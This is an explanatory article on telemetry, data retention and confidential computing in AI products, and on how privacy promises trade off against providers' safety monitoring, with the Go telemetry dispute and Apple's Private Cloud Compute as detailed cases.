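# Telemetry in AI Software: Collecting No Usage Data and the Cost to Safety Monitoring

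## What telemetry is, and what "zero" can mean

Telemetry is data about a program's use or performance that the program sends to its operator, meaning whoever ships or runs it. Engineers also use the word for readings that remote instruments transmit by radio or telephone line. Software telemetry usually covers routine details, such as which version is running, how long a page took to load, which buttons people never press, and what the program was doing when it crashed. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project for collecting such data. Its *Observability primer* divides telemetry into logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate) and traces (records of a single request's path through every service that handles it).

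Telemetry is more sensitive in AI software because people use the software by writing to it. They describe symptoms, paste in source code and ask about their immigration status, so a record of how someone used the program easily becomes a record of what they said. In response, some makers have released products that send nothing back, and some companies that host models have promised to keep nothing. "No telemetry", "zero data retention" and "we don't train on your data" cover different things, though they sound like the same promise.

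### The path of one request

When a person types a question about a health worry into a chat page, the page passes it to a model on a company's servers. The first copy of the question is on the person's own device. Some programs deliberately keep a copy there. Claude Code, a programming assistant, stores session transcripts on the user's disk in plain text for 30 days by default so the user can resume them, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Nobody else receives that copy, so it is not telemetry, though anyone who gets into the machine can read it.

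Web pages can also collect data, because chat sites, like other commercial sites, carry scripts from advertising and analytics companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chat sites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. On 15 of those 21, a single tracking company also received the user's email address. The titles leak because a chat site summarises the user's prompt and uses the summary as the page title, which is collected by scripts built to pick up things like news headlines. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 chatbots and found that on three of them, a session-replay tool, which records the page so that the site's owner can watch how people use it, sent Microsoft both the prompt and parts of the answer. It also found that Microsoft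 Copilot and ChatGPT routed analytics data through their own web addresses, so a count of outside trackers misses some of the traffic. Both studies are snapshots of a few sessions per site, and ChatGPT and Grok had already removed their trackers by the second round of tests in *Penny for Your Prompts*.

The request then crosses the internet under encryption, which hides the words but not their size or timing. Most chat services send an answer a few tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets form a pattern. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from ordinary questions by that pattern alone. They projected that, with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every target conversation, the attack would find 5 to 20% of the targets with no false alarms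 for 17 of 28 models. This result covers one topic under the researchers' own conditions, and some providers have since added countermeasures.

At the provider's end, a load balancer (the machine that spreads traffic across servers) may decrypt the request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's hardened alternative, treats this as a weakness of ordinary cloud services because engineers investigating a fault may end up logging thousands of requests, and an administrator backing up a live server during an outage may copy users' data.

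A safety classifier, an automated model that scores text for signs of harm, may check the prompt before the main model answers and then check the answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's prompt cache can hold encrypted intermediate results from the main model on the processing machines for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's owner receives whatever the model sends and keeps it under its own rules.

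After generating the answer, the provider may add a billing entry and save the conversation so the user can return to it. It may also write an abuse-monitoring log, a copy of prompts and answers kept for a limited time to find and investigate misuse. OpenAI keeps this log for up to 30 days by default. The answer then returns over the same network to the same page and its scripts. If the user files a complaint about the answer, the program may send the whole conversation to its maker again.

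### Five kinds of data

Crash and performance measurements are the most familiar kind of telemetry. After a crash, the code editor Zed sends a memory snapshot and debugging details the next time it starts. Developers use such reports to fix faults that users would not have reported themselves. The reports mostly describe the state of the machine, but a memory snapshot can contain a password or an email address that was in memory at the time.

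Usage events record what people do with a program. Zed's include the extensions of the files a user opens, the features they use and the frameworks it detects in their projects. Product teams use these events to decide what to build or drop, and on a hosted service similar records support billing and rate limits. A single event reveals very little, but Zed ties events to a random identifier, which it may link to a user's email address if they have signed in, so months of events can describe one person's working habits. Usage data can also go to someone other than the software's maker. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how an organisation can collect its employees' Claude Code usage and costs.

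A content log is a stored record of what users typed and what the model answered. It lets an operator investigate abuse, reproduce a bad answer or assemble training data, but it also reveals everything the user wrote. Engineers distinguish content logs fairly clearly from measurements of usage and performance. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for recording a single call to a model, lists the model's name, the type of any error, the token counts and a conversation identifier among its ordinary fields. The text of the prompt and the answer is opt-in, and the standard warns that it probably contains sensitive information. Some products still include content in their telemetry. Cline, a coding assistant, leaves prompts out when the user connects a model from another company, but can include both the prompt and the response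 when Cline supplies the model.

Safety signals are short outputs of monitoring, such as a category of harm and its severity, that leave out the conversation itself. Operators use them to decide whether to warn a customer, restrict an account or do nothing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the company receives only the category and severity when its automated checks raise an alert. Whether that counts as private depends on the standard. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, point out that end-to-end encryption, strictly defined, stops an outsider from learning anything derived from a message, even whether it contains a given word. A flag for "weapons, high severity" is derived from the message. For some conversations, it is also the most damaging fact anyone could extract,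 and it is more damaging if the classifier was wrong.

Users can also choose to send feedback. In Claude Code, rating a session sends only the rating. Claude Code may then ask separately whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user agrees, the transcript is uploaded and kept for up to six months. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Developers value these conversations because they show what the user is complaining about, but they are a poor sample of ordinary use, since most people never complain.

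### Four promises

A company can promise not to send data from the user's machine, not to store it, not to let staff read it, or not to train models on it. People most often confuse not storing data with not training on it. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, warned in a comparison of AI providers that a company may keep customers' text after answering, for example for security, without ever training on it. The table gives a real example of each promise. Zero data retention, in the second row, is a provider's commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions.

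| Promise | Arrangement that keeps it | What still happens |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending usage data | Claude Code on a personal plan, telemetry off | Prompts go to Anthropic, which keeps them for 30 days, or for five years with training if the user allows it |
| Not storing | Zero data retention at OpenAI | Prompts reach the company's servers, where automated systems check them |
| Not letting staff read | "Private Retention" at OpenAI | The company stores prompts and answers in encrypted logs |
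| Not training | A Claude Code transcript that a user shares after a rating | Anthropic receives it, may look at it and keeps it for up to six months |

Some of these promises imply others. If a prompt never leaves the user's machine, nobody else can store it, read it or train on it. The "not sending" promise in the table covers only usage data, so it doesn't rule out any of these for prompts. In practice, a promise not to store prompts also rules out training on them, because training needs a stored copy.

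An administrator with enough access can read a live request even on a server that stores nothing, which is why Apple lists the removal of privileged staff access as a requirement separate from deletion. OpenAI likewise tells its zero-retention customers that it does not keep their prompts and that its personnel cannot review them. Conversely, a training process can take in millions of conversations that no employee ever opens.

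### Three test cases

LM Studio (2026) is a chat program that runs models offline on the user's own computer. Its makers state that chats with those models never leave the device and that the application does not include telemetry. The program still contacts them when it checks for updates, sending its version and the operating system, and the delivery network adds the user's IP address. It also sends them searches for new models, in anonymous form.

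LM Studio's update checks need a version number, but its makers also use them to learn what hardware and software their users have. That is data about the program's use, so strictly speaking LM Studio has a very small amount of telemetry. Local conversations still stay local, which is probably the promise its users care about most. That promise doesn't cover the optional paid cloud features, which send text out under zero-retention terms.

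The second case is Zed, a code editor, with both of its telemetry settings turned off. It then sends no crash reports or usage metrics from the user's machine. These settings don't control what is sent to Zed's hosted AI, so if the user asks it to rewrite a function, the editor still sends that function to a server. Zed records token usage for billing and rate limits, but promises not to store the code or the prompt unless the user shares feedback or opts in to training-data collection.

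Claude Code does something similar on a smaller scale. Before it fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of unsafe domains. This check continues even after the user turns off all the traffic that Anthropic classes as non-essential. Users have to change a separate setting to stop it.

In the third case, a hosted service deletes the text of every request but keeps token counts and timestamps for billing. Nobody can reconstruct a conversation from these records. The service has kept a promise not to store content, but it still has telemetry. OpenAI calls records of this type "system data" and excludes them from its definition of customer content.

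Billing records show when a person works and how heavily they use the service, and sometimes more. According to McDonald and Bar Or, earlier research by Zhang and colleagues found that the length of a model's output could reveal an attribute of the request, such as the target language of a translation. McDonald and Bar Or's own attack needs the size and timing of each packet, which billing records do not contain, so its results do not apply to them. A service that keeps only billing records could accurately say that it stores no text, but not that it stores nothing.

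Once the text is gone, an operator can tell from the same records that one account sent several hundred requests overnight, but not whether they contained a company's invoices or several hundred rewordings of a request the model had refused. A safety classifier that scores each request as it comes in will catch some misuse, but Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that certain kinds become visible only when a person or program looks at many requests together.

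In the summer of 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, with human review of flagged material through a controlled process, as Business Standard reported. That same summer, OpenAI previewed a system that would leave the records under the customer's control and send OpenAI only a safety signal. Both companies faced the practical question of what an operator needs to know to keep a deployed system safe, and whether it can know this without holding people's conversations.

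## Software on the user's own machine: no telemetry, opt-in or opt-out

Developers can build AI software that runs the model on the user's own computer and contains no code that reports back. They cannot leak conversations they never receive, but they also lack the crash reports and usage counts that other developers rely on. Some compromise by asking users to volunteer the data.

### How a zero-telemetry program works

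A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run one locally, the user downloads the file once. A program then loads it into memory and does the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an answer. The arithmetic needs no network connection, so the prompt never has to leave the machine.

The program also has to store and process the user's data locally. Libre WebUI, an open-source chat interface, stores conversations, uploaded documents, settings and API keys (the passwords that let a program use a company's hosted models) on the user's machine or on a server the user runs. It encrypts them on disk, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). If someone uploads a PDF to ask questions about it, the program converts the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that help it find relevant passages. It does this locally too, unless the user has chosen a cloud service. The developers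 include no analytics code and nothing that contacts their servers.

Other makers' policies sound similar but differ in the details. LM Studio's makers tell users that they cannot supply or delete anyone's data on request because they cannot identify whose it is. They also acknowledge in their policy that an IP address, which they receive with every update check, may count as personal information. Whether they can find a person's data therefore depends partly on how quickly they delete those addresses, and they say they do so quickly.

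Msty (2025) makes a chat program with no telemetry and tells users that it could not monitor them even if it wanted to. That is a fair description of a program with no monitoring code, but a later update could add some. Msty also knows more about its paying customers than LM Studio knows about people who chat offline, because a subscription involves a name, an email address and a licence key, which Msty's payment partners handle.

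Jan, another program for running models locally, collects telemetry from users who agree to it. In December 2024, Jan (2024) released a version with settings for opting in to or out of analytics. The makers count daily active users and measure retention, or whether people keep using the program. According to Jan's *Privacy Policy*, they never collect chats, chat settings or the names of the models people use. Jan keeps the analytics for up to 12 months with PostHog, an analytics company, in the European Union. Measuring retention normally requires recognising an installation when it reports again, so even this small amount of data can form a history of its use.

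Menlo Research, the company behind Jan, also has a shorter policy, titled *Privacy*. In it, the company promises that conversation history and usage logs never leave the computer. It does not mention the optional analytics there, so a user who read only that page would not learn that they had a choice about them.

### The network contacts that remain

All of these programs still make some network connections. Msty publishes the fullest list of its connections, including those made by tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. The table combines that list with those of the other makers.

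| Contact | What leaves the machine | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update check | App version, operating system, IP address | The maker and its delivery network | LM Studio |
| Licence check | Proof of a subscription | The licensing service | Msty |
| Model search and download | Search terms, the chosen model, IP address | The maker or a model library such as Hugging Face | LM Studio, Msty |
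| Web search | The query | The search provider | LM Studio, Msty |
| MCP tool | Whatever the model passes to the tool | The tool's owner, if the tool runs remotely | Msty |
| Cloud model with the user's own key | The conversation | The model's provider | Msty, Menlo Research, Libre WebUI |

A user who has already downloaded a model can avoid all of these by disconnecting from the internet, and Msty and LM Studio still work offline.

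The last row matters most for privacy. When someone connects Msty to Claude or ChatGPT with their own key, the provider receives the whole conversation and keeps it under its own retention rules, while Msty's makers receive none of it. "No telemetry" is then true of the program, but the user can learn very little from it about the session. The lack of telemetry also barely affects safety monitoring in this case, because the provider can run the same checks on the request as on any other.

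### Checking the claim from outside

Users can look for evidence of telemetry in the source code, in a log that the program keeps, or in the machine's network traffic.

Reading the source code shows what a program could send, including things it sends only rarely. Libre WebUI and Menlo Research both invite users to do this, and Zed lists every type of telemetry event in a single source file. But most people download a finished program, which may not match the published code. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check the download by compiling the same source and confirming that the two files are identical. Remote switches are harder to rule out. Even with telemetry off, Cline requests feature flags from its servers. The maker can change these settings remotely, so the program's behaviour can depend on values that don't appear in the code. The policies of LM Studio and Msty do not offer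 source code as evidence.

A telemetry log is much easier to read. Zed has a menu command that shows what the editor has reported. But the program being checked writes the log itself, and the log covers only what the maker classes as telemetry. It also cannot show what Zed's servers record about requests to its hosted AI.

A user can capture a program's network traffic without the maker's cooperation, by running a separate tool that records every connection the computer makes, with its destination, size and time. Encryption hides the contents unless the user routes the traffic through a proxy that can decrypt it, and some programs will not connect through one. A capture also covers only what happens while it is running, so a tester will not see a Zed crash report, for example, if Zed never crashes. Data can also travel inside a connection that looks necessary. During the dispute over telemetry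 in the Go programming language, one participant pointed out that a program could be written to hide information in an innocent-looking series of words or numbers.

A network capture can prove that a program sends data, but a capture that shows no traffic is weak evidence that the program never sends any. Blocking the program's network access is more reliable, because the user no longer has to find out what it would have sent. The block has to stay in place, though, because a program can save its reports and send them when it is next online.

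### Choosing the default

A program with telemetry can either send data only after the user agrees (opt-in) or send it until the user objects (opt-out). Most people never change a default, so the default largely determines how much data the maker gets.

Opt-out telemetry is easy to describe misleadingly. Zed writes on its privacy page, *Open by design, private by default*, that it collects data "only if you say yes". Further down, it explains that telemetry is on and that users can turn it off. The second statement matches the documentation, which tells users how to disable collection and does not ask them to enable it.

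### The Go dispute

Programmers argued over this choice in unusual detail in 2023, when Russ Cox, then the technical lead of the Go programming language, suggested adding telemetry to its toolchain, the programs that compile and check Go code. Google pays for most of the toolchain's development. Cox (2023) announced the idea to the project's developers on 8 February in *Go and telemetry* and pointed them to a public discussion on GitHub.

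Cox called his design "transparent telemetry". Each program would keep counts on the user's own disk, such as how often a particular error occurred. An installation would occasionally download a public list of the counts that the Go team wanted, and it could upload only items on that list. The list would sit in a tamper-evident log, which makes it very hard to give one user a different list without someone noticing. Reports would contain weekly totals, without the order of events or any identifier for the user or machine, and the server would not record IP addresses with them. The team would publish all the raw data, so it would gain no private advantage from collecting it. The design relied on collecting very little data and did not add the random noise that differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result) would require.

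It also relied on sampling. Cox calculated that about 16,000 reports were enough to estimate a percentage to within one point with 99% confidence. The standard formula for the number of reports is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence, p is the share being estimated and e is the margin of error. The hardest case is p = 0.5, and with e = 0.01 the formula gives about 16,600. The total number of users does not appear in it, so a more popular program does not need more reports. Cox assumed at least two million installations. If 16,000 of them reported each week, that would be 0.8%, and each would send a report about once every 125 weeks. Someone who captured an installation's traffic for a month would have about a 97% chance of seeing no report at all.

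Much of the opposition was to the plan to turn the system on by default. "Opt out is a non-starter for me," one developer replied within an hour of Cox's announcement, after saying that he liked the approach otherwise. Go's GitHub discussion reached 506 comments before Cox locked it on 10 February. Some commenters asked how the team would remove junk data without recording who sent it, and whether machines that build software automatically should report at all. One doubted that an opt-out system complied with European privacy law. Others simply distrusted Google.

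Two objections would apply however well the team designed the system. One commenter argued that what people do on their own computers is none of the Go team's business until those people choose to make it so, however useful the data or good the safeguards. Another trusted the current team and thought the privacy design sound, but worried about later teams. Once a program has a channel for sending data, its makers can change what it sends, so users have to keep up with the policy, which they wouldn't have to do if the program never made the connection. This commenter thought that asking users first might be worth it even if it yielded a tenth of the value.

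Cox's best argument was that bug reports and surveys miss things. People report bugs that stop them working, but not a command that has become a little slower, and surveys are too coarse to show the range of ways people use the tools. A few commenters agreed that open-source projects needed an ethical way to collect this information. Some proposed compromises, including reminding users who had not yet chosen and having consent expire on a set date.

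By 26 February the plan was to ask users for consent. Cox filed the revised proposal on 6 March as *all: add opt-in transparent telemetry to Go toolchain*. He expected data from tens of thousands of volunteers to be less complete but good enough. However, the team would have to keep persuading people to join, and each volunteer would have to report more often. The debate was now much calmer and mostly technical. One participant wanted to replace all text in the reports with numbers, so that they could never accidentally include an embarrassing file name. Ian Lance Taylor, a Go developer, answered that the tools would send only text that the server had already requested. The proposal passed on 12 April.

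Findley (2024) reported the results in The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*. The system first shipped in October 2023 in gopls, a program that gives code editors features such as autocompletion for Go. About 100 people turned on uploading, and almost none of their data came from Windows. The team then added a prompt to the Go extension for VS Code, a popular editor. After the prompt had reached 5% of the extension's users, about 1,800 people were taking part each week, but VS Code users were now overrepresented. The formula above gives a margin of about 13 percentage points for 100 reports and three for 1,800, but it applies only to random reports, which these were not.

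The volunteers' reports were still very useful for finding bugs. The developers had marked places in gopls that the program should never reach, and the reports showed that it reached many of them. Many of the bugs were real but minor, the kind that annoy users but don't prompt them to complain. One good report is enough to reveal a bug, so a skewed sample is less of a problem for finding bugs than for estimating how common they are.

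Since version 1.23, Go has kept counts on the user's machine by default and uploaded nothing without permission. Users can look at their data before deciding whether to upload it, and they can also turn off local counting. According to Go's current documentation, the team still wants about 16,000 participants and expects to keep asking people to opt in, partly because those who replace their computers have to do so again.

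### What volunteers can hide

Suppose a program has a million users who each run it once a week, and 3% of them, or 30,000 people, opt in to telemetry. Their sessions crash 1% of the time, while everyone else's crash 2% of the time. The maker receives 300 crash reports from 30,000 sessions and concludes that the program crashes about 10,000 times a week. But the other 970,000 sessions include 19,400 unreported crashes, so the true total is 19,700, almost twice the maker's estimate.

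The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem. On 30,000 sessions it is less than 0.2 percentage points, so the wrong answer would look precise. Recruiting more volunteers of the same type wouldn't help much. If half of all users opted in, and volunteers still crashed at 1% and other users at 2%, the maker would measure a crash rate of 1% when the true rate was 1.5%.

An opt-out system has a similar bias, but usually a smaller one, because few users are missing from the data. Suppose 10% of users turn telemetry off, and the software crashes twice as often for them as for the rest. If the maker measures a crash rate of 1%, the true rate is 1.1%. A fault that affects only privacy-conscious users could still go unnoticed.

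Cox suggested correcting a skewed sample as pollsters do, by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Suppose that the program in the example crashes in 0.8% of sessions on Linux and 2.8% on Windows, and that Windows accounts for 10% of the volunteers but 58.5% of all users. The volunteers' overall crash rate is 1%. If the maker knows the true shares from a survey, it can multiply each system's crash rate by its true share and add the results to get the correct rate, 1.97%. This works only because the whole difference between the volunteers' rate and the true rate comes from the operating system. If volunteers have fewer crashes because they are experienced programmers with newer computers, weighting by operating system will not correct for it. Weighting also needs at least some data from every group, and the Go team's first volunteers sent almost none from Windows.

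Comparisons over time are more reliable. If a new release doubles everyone's crash rate, the volunteers' rate doubles too, so the maker can see that something has gone wrong without knowing the true rate among all users.

### What AI coding tools send by default

Most makers of AI coding tools have chosen to collect telemetry by default, the approach Go gave up. Anthropic's Claude Code sends performance and usage measurements unless the user turns them off. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes similar metrics for its coding agent, Codex. They cover which tools the agent used, whether the user approved an action, and which settings differ from the defaults, but not the commands themselves. Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration*, a guide to its command-line assistant, also lists usage statistics as on by default. dbt Labs' *dbt Wizard CLI data use and telemetry* describes an assistant for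 people who work with databases that sends session and tool records but no prompts, answers or queries.

| Tool | Sent to the maker by default | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, plus error logs | Separate settings for measurements and errors, or one for all non-essential traffic |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Usage and health metrics | One analytics setting |
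| Gemini CLI (Google) | Usage statistics | One setting |
| Cline | Features, tasks, errors and token counts, with a device identifier | One setting, though a few required events may continue in VS Code |
| Zed | Usage metrics and crash reports | Separate settings for each |
| dbt Wizard (dbt Labs) | Sessions, turns, tool names and token use | Any of three settings, including the `DO_NOT_TRACK` variable |

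Cline sends telemetry even if the user supplies their own key for another company's model, and one of its required events records that the user turned telemetry off. Claude Code sends measurements and error reports by default for customers who connect directly to Anthropic, but usually not for those who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Codex can also export detailed logs of its work to a server that the user chooses. This export is off by default and leaves out the text of prompts unless the user chooses to include it.

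GitHub applied an opt-out default to much more sensitive data. Since 24 April 2026 (the date also given in The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*), the company has trained models on what individual users type into its Copilot assistant and what they get back, unless they opt out. This can include code from private repositories if Copilot processes it while the user is working. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, and people who had already refused an earlier data-collection setting stay opted out. GitHub says it made the change because training on Microsoft employees' interactions led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. The default matters more here than in the Go dispute because opting out late stops further collection, but users cannot easily remove their code from a model already trained on it.

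### When the model itself is on the user's machine

A company that makes a chat program without telemetry can't see how people use it. If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the developer can't see how people use the downloaded model, whether or not chat programs include telemetry. Weights are only numbers and contain no code that could send usage data. Even if the developer released them with a program that sent such data, users could load the weights into a different program.

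The site that hosts the file can count downloads, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a company with thousands of customers. The count also leaves out copies that people pass on to each other. If another company offers the model as an online service, that company can monitor its users, but the developer learns only what the company chooses to share.

The developer also cannot recall a model after release. The operator of a hosted service can close the account of someone who is using it to write malware, or quickly change its filters for everyone. The developer of a released model can remove the download page or publish a safer version, but existing copies will keep working. Users can delete any safety classifier supplied with the weights, and they can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Any protection meant to withstand a determined user must therefore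 be in the weights before release, and the user may still be able to remove it.

The developer then has to learn about harm from other people, such as victims, police, journalists and security researchers. Their reports usually arrive after the damage and may not identify the model, since a fraudulent email, for example, does not show which model wrote it.

Supporters of local software can reply that no company holds a central store of these conversations for a hacker to steal, an employee to browse or a court to demand. LM Studio's makers say they may have to disclose information to the authorities in rare cases, but they have no local chats to hand over. The conversations still exist on each user's disk, but a break-in to one laptop exposes one person's history rather than the millions that a breach at a large provider could expose.

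This is a strong argument about the risk to users, but it does not address the risk to people whom a user harms. They gain nothing from the privacy of the conversation in which someone planned the harm. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. If a small model can do little more than a search engine, the developer loses little by being unable to see how people use it. That lack of information is much more serious with a model that could give real help to someone attacking a hospital's network, and the developer has to judge the risk before release, without evidence from actual use.

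## Hosted services that delete or cannot read what they process

Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, so people must send their prompts there to use them. The server needs the text in readable form while the model processes it. An operator that does not want to keep a record can promise by contract to delete the text afterwards. It can also build the server so that its own staff have no practical way to read the text, and let the user's device verify this before sending anything.

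### Zero data retention by contract

Companies usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log has the same default limit.

Customers have to apply for zero data retention, and OpenAI decides on each application individually. It also offers a weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps the customer's text out of the abuse log but still allows features that save data. Under full zero retention, OpenAI's servers ignore any instruction to store the answer. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, according to its *API and data retention*, so a company that opens a second account has to ask again. On Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, customers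 can get zero retention for OpenAI's models only through an approved change to abuse monitoring, which Microsoft typically reserves for companies with a managed enterprise contract.

Retention terms depend on the seller as well as the model. When a company buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon processes the company's data, so Amazon's terms apply.

Personal subscriptions normally don't qualify for these arrangements. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, and OpenAI offers its controls to API organisations and projects. One reason is that a chat app has to store past conversations in order to show them to users. Another is safety, which is partly why Anthropic keeps consumers' prompts and answers. OpenAI also makes its zero-retention customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.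 A hospital with a legal department can take on that work, but an individual subscriber probably can't.

### What the terms leave out

Zero retention covers the simplest use of a model, in which a program sends a prompt and gets an answer. It mostly excludes features that have to save data to work.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt and answer | Covered | Covered |
| Large batches processed later | Not covered, kept until deleted | Not covered, kept for 29 days |
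| Files uploaded for repeated use | Not covered, kept until deleted or expired | Not covered, kept until deleted or expired |
| Code that the model runs on the provider's machines | Temporary files, deleted with the container that runs the code | Not covered, kept for up to 30 days |

Customers can leave a zero-retention arrangement without noticing, and Anthropic warns them not to rely on the API to block excluded features. For example, recent versions of its web search tool filter results by running code, which is an excluded feature, so a developer who upgrades the tool has to turn that filtering off to stay within the arrangement. But when an organisation has set up the API for US health data, requests that include an excluded feature fail with an error. Anthropic also disables features that need storage when a business turns on zero retention for Claude Code.

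Even the covered features can store data briefly. OpenAI's background mode, for answers that take a long time, stores the answer on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect it. OpenAI also keeps spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue. Anthropic caches the templates that tell Claude how to format structured data, and keeps them for up to 24 hours after their last use. It warns health customers not to put patient details in these templates.

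Some records last much longer. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Anthropic's older *Data input controls and audit* gave a retention period of seven years for such scores. OpenAI's abuse log normally contains both customers' text and information derived from it, such as classifier outputs. Under zero retention, the company promises to exclude the text but makes no such promise about the outputs.

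Providers can also keep the text itself. If Anthropic flags a Claude Code session for breaking its policy, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires providers to report when they learn of it. If the scan finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under zero retention. A reviewer could therefore see an innocent family photograph that was flagged by mistake. Anthropic's exception is broader and covers data of any type that the company needs to keep to comply with the law or combat misuse.

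Since June 2026, customers on these ordinary terms have also needed special authorisation or a different arrangement to use Anthropic's most capable models.

### Checking text before deleting it

An operator can check every request and still delete the text, because a safety classifier needs the text only while processing it. The server decrypts the prompt and holds it in working memory, where the classifier, often a smaller model, scores it for each type of harm. If a score passes a threshold, the server can refuse the request or flag the account. Otherwise the main model starts to answer, and a classifier can check the answer as it is generated and stop it partway. The server then saves the scores with the account and the time, and frees the memory that held the text.

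The operator has to decide whether to keep a flagged conversation before the service deletes it. It cannot later retrieve a request that scored just below the threshold, or run last month's requests through a better classifier.

A service that has only a classifier's scores also has trouble telling correct flags from false ones. Suppose customers send a million requests, 100 of them harmful. If the classifier catches 90 of those but also flags one in every thousand harmless requests, it produces about 1,090 flags, of which only 8% are correct. A reviewer could sort through them fairly quickly by reading the text, but can't do so from the scores alone.

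Microsoft acknowledges that detection on Azure may be less accurate when nobody reviews the text. By default, it may copy a sample of flagged prompts and answers to an isolated store for a reviewer to examine. It stores no prompts for customers with modified monitoring, but notifies them of suspected abuse and advises them to be ready to respond to avoid a service interruption. These customers therefore have to investigate the suspected abuse, which they can do only if they have kept their own records.

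### How a trusted execution environment works

A customer with a zero-retention contract cannot see whether a server wrote a prompt to disk. Apple points out that a cloud company could accidentally add logging in a software update and no outside researcher could tell. Apple's answer, as summarized in a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), is to remove prohibited capabilities instead of merely forbidding their use.

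The usual tool is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read. The processor encrypts that part's memory and blocks other software on the same machine from reading it. Users also need remote attestation, a signed hardware report that lets them check from a distance which software a server is running. A typical request goes through five steps:

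1. As the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading. Changing a single byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The software creates a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages to it and a private one for decrypting them. The private key stays inside the protected memory. The chip signs a report containing both the software's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the public key.
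3. The user's device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a version on a public list. If either check fails, the device sends nothing.
4. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The machines that pass it along see scrambled data.
5. The software decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer and clears the memory.

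The public key has to be in the signed report. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a genuine report from an honest server, attach their own key and read everything the device sent.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on iOS and macOS. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that prevents anyone from copying the decryption keys. The server can run only programs that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add to the approved programs while the server is running.

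The program that runs the model on Apple's server deletes a user's data when it finishes the request. The server also regularly recycles the memory areas that handle requests, in case any data remains. Each time it restarts, it chooses a new random encryption key for its disk and never saves the old one, so nobody can read anything a faulty program wrote there before the restart.

Apple restricted its own engineers more than most cloud companies do. Engineers usually fix a failing server by reading its logs and connecting through a remote shell, which lets them run any command. Apple's servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. To see the requests behind a strange error, an engineer would have to change the server software in a new release, which users' devices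 would reject unless Apple had added it to the public list.

An attacker might still break into one server and try to send a particular politician's requests there. Apple's defence, which it calls target diffusion, is to hide the user's identity from the machines that direct traffic. Each request carries a single-use credential that shows the device is authorised without identifying it, and an outside company's relay hides the device's internet address. The device also encrypts each request for only a few of the servers, so a single compromised machine could read only a small share of the traffic.

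To let outsiders check this, Apple keeps a tamper-evident public log of the software's fingerprints and publishes the software within 90 days of logging it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced source code for some components and rewards for finding ways to break the guarantees. An early commentary by the security company Trail of Bits, *PCC* (2024), judged the design far better than many existing ones. It added that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it used the system to run models, the only use Apple described, and not to train them.

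Independent researchers can examine the software much more easily than the hardware. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives at the data centre. But Apple makes the chip, certifies it, writes the software and makes the phone that checks them. The system protects users against a rogue administrator or a thief in the data centre, but much less against Apple itself if the company decides to deceive them at the factory.

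In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a public record of the machines involved, and attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak data. Using more than one manufacturer makes a secret arrangement with any one of them less useful, but users have to rely on more companies. Apple phased in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not get all of them.

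### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta had a harder promise to keep, because end-to-end encryption already kept it from reading WhatsApp messages, and a model on a server can't summarise a message it can't read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes a system built on AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software, and Fastly runs the relay that hides users' IP addresses. According to PPC Land, Meta has also put WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its AI, on the same system.

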